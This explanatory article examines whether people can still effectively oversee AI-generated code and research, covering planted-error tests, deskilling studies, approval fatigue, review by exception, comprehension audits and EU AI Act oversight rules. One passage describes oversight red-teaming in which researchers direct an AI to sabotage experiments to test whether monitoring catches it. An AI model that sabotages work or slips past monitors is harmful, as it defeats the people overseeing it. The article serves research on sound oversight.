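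The result depends on several assumptions. Yin and colleagues don't allow negative payments, but a shop that could fine its reviewer for every missed error wouldn't need such large bonuses. The reviewer in the model also cares only about money and effort, while many programmers would be ashamed to let a bad change through. Knowledge at Wharton expresses doubt that professional norms alone are enough when the AI rarely fails.

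Experiments suggest that people do put less effort into checking. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, even though they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and varied the quality of their AI. According to a popular account quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI grew careless and made worse decisions than those with the worse AI.

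People's beliefs about an AI's ability may matter as much as the ability itself. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a worker divides limited effort between doing each project well and finishing more projects. If she judges the AI accurately, a more capable AI always improves the joint result. If she overrates it, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range of capability a better AI makes the result worse. If she underrates it, the result still improves as the AI does, but more slowly.

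Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors. If the manager puts a known mistake into 5% of changes and pays the programmer £40 for each one she catches, careful checking earns her an average of £2 a change, which covers her effort however good the model is. The manager has to remove any planted errors she misses. She must also be unable to recognise the planted errors without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past. They tested the scheme on survey and protein data with an assumed formula for how reviewers respond to pay, so it still needs a trial with real reviewers.

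Planted errors might also help by letting reviewers see errors more often. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports a field experiment in which workers labelled rare events and received feedback on some examples. Workers missed fewer rare events when half of these examples contained the event than when a fifth did.

### The irony of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation weakens operators' skills in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The irony, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises it, is that the operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline as the system does more, so she is least prepared when she has to step in.

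Bainbridge also saw that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so they had skills that their successors would never have the chance to learn. The programmer at the shop learned to handle dates by making mistakes with them, but a colleague who starts next year may only ever have approved a model's fixes.

Readers of this research can easily confuse losing a skill with never acquiring it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies mostly follow students and novices, while records of AI use at work mostly come from people who already have the skill and don't show whether they are losing it. An experienced engineer counts as a learner when she takes up an unfamiliar tool. So neither experiments on learning nor a company's usage data can establish whether experts forget what they know.

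### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the clearest experiment, which concerns learners. It recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for a year or more but didn't know Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All of them completed two tasks with Trio, and a random half had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution if asked.

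In the study, published by Anthropic, participants had 35 minutes for the Trio tasks and 25 minutes for a quiz, which everyone took without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had worked by hand averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The assistant group's median time on the tasks was a few minutes shorter, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

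A gap of 17 points is large, and because people were randomly assigned, it is unlikely to reflect an existing difference between the two groups (p = 0.01). But they worked for about half an hour and were tested immediately afterwards. Someone who uses Trio for a year with an assistant might catch up or fall further behind. According to Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, the finding matters, but the study's design limits what can be concluded from it. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke likewise questions whether the study proves, as people say, that AI makes you "slower and dumber". The study did not test intelligence or the engineers' existing skill in Python.

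A later experiment, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), comes closer to the reviewer's job. Developers worked faster with AI tools but then took longer over activities that required understanding the code, such as finding bugs. The result is tentative because the experiment had at most 35 participants. The developers were generally aware that they understood the generated code less well. This is more encouraging than the earlier findings about people who overestimate themselves, because reviewers who know they haven't understood a change can go back to it.

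### Essays and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) drew far more public attention and introduced many people to the phrase "cognitive debt". In the study, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Eighteen of the participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT.

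The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at recalling what they had written. *PAUSE* (2026), which reviews such research, reports that some of the effects persisted when they later wrote unaided.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise serious objections to the original study. By their calculation, it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, since many researchers aim for 80%, but the fourth session, with 18 people in two groups, would fall short of almost any standard. The analysis of brain activity involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and *Your Brain on ChatGPT* doesn't make clear how it corrected for running so many. It also contradicts itself about which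 group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

The measures are also a weak guide to understanding. Weaker connectivity could reflect a different strategy or lower motivation. People are bound to quote an essay less accurately if they didn't compose the sentences, and someone can remember an argument without being able to recite a line. Stanković and colleagues also note that people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used nothing. That doesn't fit the idea that the debt grows steadily with the amount of help.

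An analysis of a much larger dataset, cited in *PAUSE*, supports the broader worry. It covers 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised retention tests. Many other things changed for students in those years, but the comparison between types of problem makes it harder to attribute the results to those changes.

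### Endoscopists after using AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of people who already had the skill. It compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four centres in Poland carried out without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

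The drop is too large to attribute easily to chance, and the outcome matters to patients. But the researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random and had no comparison centres without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. A heavier workload could be one cause, since the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors find fewer growths. The doctors might also have kept their skills but got used to the tool directing their attention, in which case they might recover quickly without it.

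If workload was the cause, the study is evidence about volume, not skill. An employer would also have trouble telling the two apart, since a reviewer who misses more errors than last year may have lost skill or may just have too much to read.

### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

Among the engineers who learned Trio with the assistant, quiz scores varied widely with how they used it. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, about as well as people who had no AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more able or curious ones may simply have asked more questions. Still, how they used it could plausibly affect their scores, because someone who asks why a program hangs and then repairs it herself does most of the thinking that the quiz tested.

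Asking questions may also take little time. The abstract of *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* mentions some productivity gain only for participants who fully delegated their tasks. A manager who measures output will therefore tend to reward full delegation, even though people learn least from it.

Some developers say AI has widened their abilities. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, reports a survey that asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Of these, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% described work that had been out of their reach, and 12.4% described new kinds of work such as building and directing agents. Some also reported learning new skills. The survey recorded developers' own impressions and didn't test what they could do unaided. Work that was out of their reach may also be work they can't judge,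 which is the problem of domain drift described earlier. Choudhuri acknowledges this problem, arguing that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves developers to supply the missing judgement.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that more AI assistance can lower productivity when people's skill depends on how they work, though it doesn't predict that this will happen. Together, the studies give good evidence that people learn less when a model does the work for them, at least over a short period. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker, and most of it comes from one uncontrolled study.

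### How agents wear out their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi blame weak oversight more on the design of AI agents than on the people who use them. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, and what it might lead to, while trying to get her own work done. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than she can read them.

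Many agents also stop to ask for permission. The programmer reads the first few requests, but by the fortieth of the morning she is clicking "approve" without reading so that the agent will continue. Researchers call this approval fatigue. Adding more requests would make it worse, even though it would seem to increase oversight.

The paper reports that experienced developers fall back on shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often right, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests may miss flaws. Mitchell and colleagues add that AI developers often use people's responses to improve their models, so careless approvals can feed into the training of later models.

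The paper recommends that developers interrupt users only when a decision matters, and help them regain an understanding of what the agent has been doing. It also recommends that employers train people to notice fatigue, rotate them between duties and give them work that maintains their skills. These proposals are sensible and supported by decades of research on automation, although much of that research concerns other kinds of system. The essay study, part of the paper's evidence for cognitive decline, is too weak to add much.

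### Steering by goals and reviewing exceptions

Others think it is a mistake to have people keep reading everything. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, set out steps for moving away from this in "Steps of AI Adoption", published in July 2026. Bodkin and colleagues describe the later steps. At step 3, automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive do most of the checking, and people intervene only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run at once while "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3 and moving towards step 4.

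People who run large organisations review only some of the work. The head of a bank doesn't read every loan agreement, and would do her job badly if she tried. Reviewing AI outputs selectively could also make better use of reviewers' attention. Suppose a company's AI agents make 10,000 changes a week, of which 100 are bad. If reviewers rush through all 10,000 and catch 30% of the bad ones, 70 get through. If an automatic monitor instead flags 60 of the bad changes, along with about 200 good ones, the reviewers can read only those and take more care. If they catch 80% of the 60, which is 48, then 52 bad changes get through.

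It also eases the contracting problem. Nearly a quarter of the flagged changes are bad, so a bonus of about £9 would make careful checking worthwhile in the earlier example, compared with £200 when 1% of changes are bad. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the fact-checking experiment, makes a similar case in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. He suggests that automating decisions where the AI is confident and saving people for harder cases may work better than keeping them nominally involved in everything.

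Everything then depends on the monitor. In general, review by exception catches more than hurried reading if

r × c > h,

where r is the share of bad changes that the monitor flags, c is the share of flagged ones that careful reviewers catch, and h is the share they would catch by rushing through everything. With c at 80% and h at 30%, the monitor has to flag at least 37.5% of the bad changes. That sounds easy, but nobody reads the changes it doesn't flag, so the company can't observe r directly. It would have to pull some unflagged changes at random and read those carefully as well. And as the experiments on routing by confidence showed, a model's own confidence can be a poor guide to where it is wrong.

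Bodkin and colleagues object that none of Cherny's steps includes a check that people still understand the work, and they propose adding comprehension audits. Steering by intent also requires knowledge, as the programmer would find if she tried to specify everything her billing system must do.

Bainbridge's irony applies here because people who see only the exceptions get the hardest cases and no practice on ordinary ones. If the careful reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, the monitor would have to flag 75% of the bad changes to do better than hurried readers who had kept their skills. One remedy raised in the Wharton discussion is to take the AI away from time to time so that people stay in practice. For the programmer, that could mean writing every tenth date fix herself, even though the model would do it much faster.

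## Tests of whether human understanding is still adequate

Writing every tenth date fix herself may keep the programmer in practice, but her manager still won't know whether she catches the model's mistakes. Her overall accuracy could mislead him. Suppose the model gets 5% of its changes wrong. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 95% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong changes but sends back 5% of the good ones is right about 94% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8). The first reviewer is right more often but lets through five times as many wrong changes.

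A useful test has to measure how well people do when the model is wrong and, separately, how often they reject good work. In the study by Shi and colleagues, candidate answers barely changed people's overall accuracy but greatly reduced their accuracy on the items the model got wrong.

### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to put known errors among ordinary outputs and count how many the reviewer catches. The share she misses estimates her false positive rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a similar test for people who oversee high-risk systems. Researchers would watch them work for a set period and record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions.

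A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of the programmer's catch rate. If she catches 14 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85% (a 95% confidence interval). If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%. The manager also needs to count the correct changes she rejects, because she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

The result can also help him estimate how many real errors she missed. Suppose she catches 16 of 20 planted errors and finds 12 real ones in the same batch. If the real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, she found about 80% of them too, so there were about 15 and she missed about 3. If they are harder to find and she found only half, she missed 12.

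Real errors may well be harder to catch than planted ones. People can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and a flaw that a colleague inserts by hand may look clumsier than one from a model that training has made convincing. Reusing real mistakes that an earlier reviewer missed reduces this problem, but testers can reuse only the mistakes that someone eventually found.

A reviewer who misses an error may not have understood the change, or she may have been reading her eightieth of the day. To find out which, the manager can give her the same change again with plenty of time and a warning that it contains an error. If she finds it this time, the workload is the more likely cause. If she still can't, she probably doesn't understand that part of the system well enough.

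AI companies could run a more ambitious version, which Chan and colleagues call oversight red-teaming. For example, researchers direct an AI to sabotage experiments and see whether the company's usual oversight would catch it. They have to do this in an isolated environment to prevent real damage, which makes the test less realistic. Bodkin and colleagues add that the test mainly covers automatic monitoring, so a company could pass even if its staff understood very little.

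### Testing the person and the model together

A person's performance may depend on how good a model's advice is. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University developed joint activity testing to measure this. People work through cases in which the AI does well, moderately or badly, and the researchers examine the results separately for each level of AI performance.

They used the method in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses took part. Each participant reviewed ten patients' records, including vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. A good participant would be more concerned about patients heading for an emergency than about the others.

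Participants worked under four conditions:

- without AI help
- with a predicted percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- with AI annotations that pointed out relevant data
- with both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than they did without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

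These percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the average difference between their ratings of emergencies and other cases without AI. Suppose they rate emergencies three points higher than other cases without AI. If a misleading prediction then lowers their concern about an emergency by three points, they are 100% worse, because they rate that patient as no more urgent than a stable one.

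The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so the two seemed to have complementary strengths. But participants consistently got these easy cases wrong when they saw a misleading prediction. Once they had seen a prediction, the annotations made little difference, even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. The researchers' later analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that laziness wasn't the cause.

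A hospital that looked only at the average could easily miss the harm from a few bad predictions. Suppose 95 predictions in 100 make nurses 60% better and the other five make them 110% worse. The average improvement is still 51.5%, which would seem an excellent reason to buy the system.

The study doesn't show how often such harm would occur on a real ward, because the largest losses come from the most misleading predictions. Also, nearly all the participants were students. Experienced nurses might resist bad advice better, but AI Frontiers warns that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. A hospital therefore can't replace the test with a rule that only senior staff may use the system.

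Joint testing can detect when bad advice leads people to make mistakes they wouldn't have made alone, which planted errors by themselves can't show. But it is slow and expensive, and its developers accept that no set of cases covers everything that can go wrong. It also can't show whether people who resisted the bad advice understood the case or just distrusted the machine.

### Reviewing past defects

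A company can also go back over old work and learn from errors that nobody planted. Chan and colleagues propose doing this for AI research through "oversight effectiveness retrospectives." The company randomly samples AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each sample, it records whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects were found, when, and how serious they were. It then reports, for each level of severity, the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects went unnoticed.

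Suppose the shop found 50 faults in its spring changes, 40 during review and 10 after release. In its autumn changes it found only 30, but 15 of those were found after release. The total fell, but the share that got past the reviewer rose from 20% to 50%. To compare the two seasons fairly, the shop should count only faults found no later than, say, 90 days after release, because there has been more time to find faults in the spring changes.

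A track record contains only the failures that somebody noticed, so its figures will improve if reviewers stop understanding the work and nobody else finds the faults. Chan and colleagues point out that existing checks may also be better at catching human errors than AI errors. Defects are fairly easy to define in code, but readers of a scientific paper may disagree about whether something is a defect, or discover it only years later.

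Retrospectives would take more work than any other oversight measure Chan and colleagues recommend to companies. Bodkin and colleagues object that the results also come after the defects have done any harm they can, and that the proposal doesn't specify how bad the figures must get before a company should stop. But retrospectives are the only one of these tests to use real errors from the company's own work, so they are a good check on whether the planted errors are realistic.

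### Explaining the work without help

A quicker test is to ask the person to explain an output without the model's help. Lin and colleagues recommend doing this periodically. Of the three capacities behind the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, these checks test reconstruction most directly, and they can reveal a gap in understanding before it causes harm.

Whether a test reveals gaps in understanding depends largely on its questions. The programmer could correctly explain every line of the fix for double charges without realising that a crash can lose a charge. An examiner who asks what happens if the server crashes after it stores the key will find this gap, but the examiner has to know enough to ask that question.

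A poor explanation can also mislead, because some experienced reviewers recognise a bad change at once but struggle to say how they knew. An employer who relied only on explanations might replace such a reviewer with someone who talks well about code but catches fewer errors.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues have developed this kind of check into a formal procedure for leading AI companies, called a comprehension audit. The people responsible for AI-assisted work must explain it to an independent examiner, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. Regulators already test the knowledge of pilots and nuclear plant operators, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes an AI company stop work that its staff can't show they understand.

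The auditors choose a contribution, which is a piece of research or engineering that a person or team is accountable for. It could be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models, and it may include hundreds of code changes. The auditors study the contribution before they tell the team about the audit. They then call a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes at short notice, so that the team has no time to learn what it should already know.

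The auditors examine the core contributors, who directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it AI did. Each important aspect needs at least one contributor who can explain it, but nobody has to know everything. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions. They also have to say if they learned something only after finishing the contribution, because the auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work.

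The required depth varies by subject:

| Tier | Subject | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process behind the work | A thorough grasp, including reasons for the main decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | Good knowledge and evidence of proper care |
| Limited | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field in general understands |

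The limited tier keeps the standard achievable. For the rest, the auditors give one of three grades:

- **Pass:** someone on the team can adequately explain every important aspect. Small gaps may lead to recommendations.
- **Conditional pass:** the team falls short in a less critical area, or has lost knowledge because a colleague left. It gets a deadline for putting this right.
- **Failure:** the team has a critical gap, or a general pattern of poor understanding in something important.

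After a failure, the company must pause development of the contribution and the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use. The pause lasts until the auditors confirm that the team has filled the gap. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. Individuals are not supposed to face discipline or a worse performance review.

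Bodkin and colleagues give two fictional examples, which a Claude model drafted and they edited. In one, a team fails an audit of software it built to run many training experiments and automatically pass the best resulting model to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every change, and the automatic checks passed. The team leader describes the design well and says runs that stop early don't enter the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where the program excludes them, the team discovers that the program instead fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody at the meeting knows whether this has happened.

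In the other, a benchmark gives a strange result. An engineer runs it again, gets a normal score and reports only that one. The engineer can name three possible causes and explain the decision not to investigate further, but can't justify leaving out the first run. Bodkin and colleagues consider this poor scientific judgement rather than a lack of understanding, so the team passes, with a recommendation to analyse errors more rigorously. That seems generous, since knowing why a result can be trusted is part of understanding it. A team can also pass the audit even if its work is wrong.

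### How many audits are enough

Auditors can't examine every contribution, so they have to take a sample. Let f be the share of contributions whose teams would fail an audit. If the auditors choose at random, the chance that one audit ends in a pass is 1 − f, and the chance that n audits all do is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance d of finding at least one failure is therefore

d = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Solving for n gives the number of audits needed:

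n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f).

If a quarter of contributions would fail and the company wants a 99% chance of finding at least one, n is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, so it needs 17. Bodkin and colleagues give the numbers for other cases:

| True failure rate | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
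| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter are thus enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding. They are much less useful for showing that all is well. If all 17 end in a pass, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one at which 17 passes would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)¹⁷ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 16%.

Even if teams pass every test in a quarter, they might still fail to understand up to about one in six contributions. The company would need 59 passes in a row to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

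The calculation also assumes that an audit always exposes a lack of understanding. If audits caught it only half the time, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and the company would need 35 audits instead of 17. Contributions from the same team will also tend to give similar results, so auditors who examine several of them will learn less about the company than the formula implies.

Auditors are more likely to find cases of poor understanding if they concentrate on suspicious ones, such as teams whose output has grown while their review comments have become sparser. Bodkin and colleagues suggest other warning signs, including vaguer instructions to agents and less time spent inspecting the agents' work. But they want some audits to remain random, because otherwise the company couldn't tell whether understanding was getting worse overall or auditors were just getting better at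 finding bad cases.

### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 auditor hours and 150 staff hours, or roughly 45 and 7 per audit, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. A leading AI company can easily afford this, although 59 audits would take some 2,700 auditor hours. Finding the auditors may be harder than paying them, because they need the technical knowledge of the people they examine and must be independent of the company. Few organisations meet both requirements, and those few mostly rely on AI companies' voluntary cooperation.

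Teams might also rehearse for an audit. Short notice makes this harder, and so do follow-up questions, which exposed the gap in the first fictional case. Bodkin and colleagues hope that people will answer honestly if they don't fear punishment, but even then a manager has good reason to coach the team, because a failed audit can delay a release. A team that crams successfully will at least understand its work by the end, but too late to inform the decisions it has already made.

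Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues admit that the grading rules are immature, and want a pilot to test whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot finds no gaps, they won't be able to tell whether the staff understand their work or the audit is too weak. The pilot also wouldn't show how teams behave when a release is at stake, because the company wouldn't have to pause anything.

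The most serious problem with relying on a team's explanations is that explaining a system and finding its faults are different skills. Auditors could test both by also giving the team a copy of its own code with a planted fault and asking it to find the fault. Including this test in the pilot would help show whether explanations are enough, since a team might explain its work well but fail to find the planted faults.

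Audits may do some good even if they measure understanding imperfectly. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Knowing that their work might be audited could have the same effect on people, including on the many contributions that auditors never examine.

### Video explanations at STOC 2027

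STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced experimental rules for 2027, including a test of whether authors understand their papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, so every submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

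A video takes far less work than an audit because no examiner has to prepare for it. An author who can't explain the paper coherently may decide not to submit it, especially when their name will be public. But authors can rehearse a video, record it again or read from a model-written script, and nobody can interrupt with a question. The rule is more likely to catch authors who have no idea what their paper proves than those who have misunderstood one step.

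Watching the videos also takes time. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, while the two previous editions drew about 800. If each video lasted twenty minutes, watching them all once would take 555 hours.

Candidates for academic jobs may face a harder test. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty to change how hiring committees evaluate research. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, and with only three papers they have time to do so.

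### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law may eventually make such tests more common in Europe, because Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. These include certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- properly understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
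- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use its output, or override it
- intervene or stop the system safely

The duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so they depend on the system and its risks. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

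Article 14 mainly addresses developers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. A hospital can't meet that duty just by buying a well-designed product.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but it weakened a related duty on employers, who previously had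 to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy and now need only take measures to support it.

The Act doesn't specify how much understanding is "proper" or when oversight is "effective". *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight. The first is that people can take over from the system, the second is that they can detect its errors, and the third is that they work with it well enough to reduce both its mistakes and the ones they introduce when they intervene. A nurse could meet the first standard by switching off a monitor and still miss most of the cases where it wrongly indicates that a patient is fine.

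Langer and colleagues expect compliance tests to lie somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An overseer who catches no errors could still satisfy every item. An experiment would measure whether overseers catch errors, but it costs much more, and the result may not apply to another workplace or a new version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results aren't clear. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

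Those standards are hard to set for the same reason that a minimum level of understanding is hard to set. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that there is no ground truth for what is "safe enough". *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the requirement to be aware of automation bias is also hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on developers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and finished only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management.

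In the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how companies should provide the required human overseer or how anyone will enforce the requirement. Requiring overseers to catch a minimum share of planted errors would give inspectors something definite to check, although regulators would still have to choose that share for each use.

### A checklist for one reviewer

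Suppose the shop wants to know whether the programmer can remain the only reviewer of model-written changes to its billing system. Her manager could do the following every quarter:

1. **Set a limit on accepted errors.** The shop decides that at most one change in 200 (0.5%) may be wrong and still reach customers. An outside engineer checks a random sample of the model's changes thoroughly and estimates that 2% are wrong. She may therefore miss at most a quarter of the wrong changes (0.005 / 0.02), so she has to catch 75%.
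2. **Plant twenty faults among her ordinary work.** Five concern monthly dates, five concern double charges, five lose a charge after a crash and five allow unauthorised refunds. The manager removes any she misses before release and records how many sound changes she sends back.
3. **Vary the model's advice.** Half of the faulty changes come with a confident note from the model that the change is safe, and the other half come without a note. The manager compares how many she catches in each half.
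4. **Ask for an explanation.** Once a month, a colleague picks one of her approved changes at random. The same day, she explains without AI how it works and how it could fail, and looks for a fault in an altered copy.
5. **Record real faults.** For each one, the shop notes how serious it was, whether she reviewed the change and how long the fault went unnoticed.

Each measurement has a result that would show her understanding, or at least her review, is no longer enough:

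| Measurement | Warning result |
|---|---|
| All planted faults | She catches 11 or fewer of 20 |
| Planted faults of one kind | She catches none or one of five |
| Effect of the model's notes | She catches clearly fewer faults with a note, two quarters in a row |
| Unaided explanation | She can't say how the change could fail, or the code contradicts her answer |
| Real faults | A growing share come to light only after release |

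The first two limits allow for bad luck. A reviewer who really catches 75% of faults would catch 11 or fewer of 20 only about 4% of the time, and at most one of five less than 2% of the time. A score of 19 or 20 would be good evidence that she meets the standard. A score from 12 to 18 is inconclusive, and the manager should plant more faults the next quarter. If she passes only by sending back far more sound changes than before, she may be rejecting whatever she can't follow. That is safe, but it suggests that her understanding of the system is declining.

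Suppose she catches all five date faults, four of the refund faults, three of the double charges and one of the lost charges. Her total of 13 doesn't show whether she understands the changes well enough, but catching only one of the five lost charges suggests a gap. The manager returns the four changes with the lost charges she missed, tells her that each contains a fault, and gives her a free afternoon to look. She still can't find them, so her workload is probably not the problem. She can go on approving date fixes alone, but a second engineer should review any change that affects what happens after a crash until she can find lost-charge faults herself.
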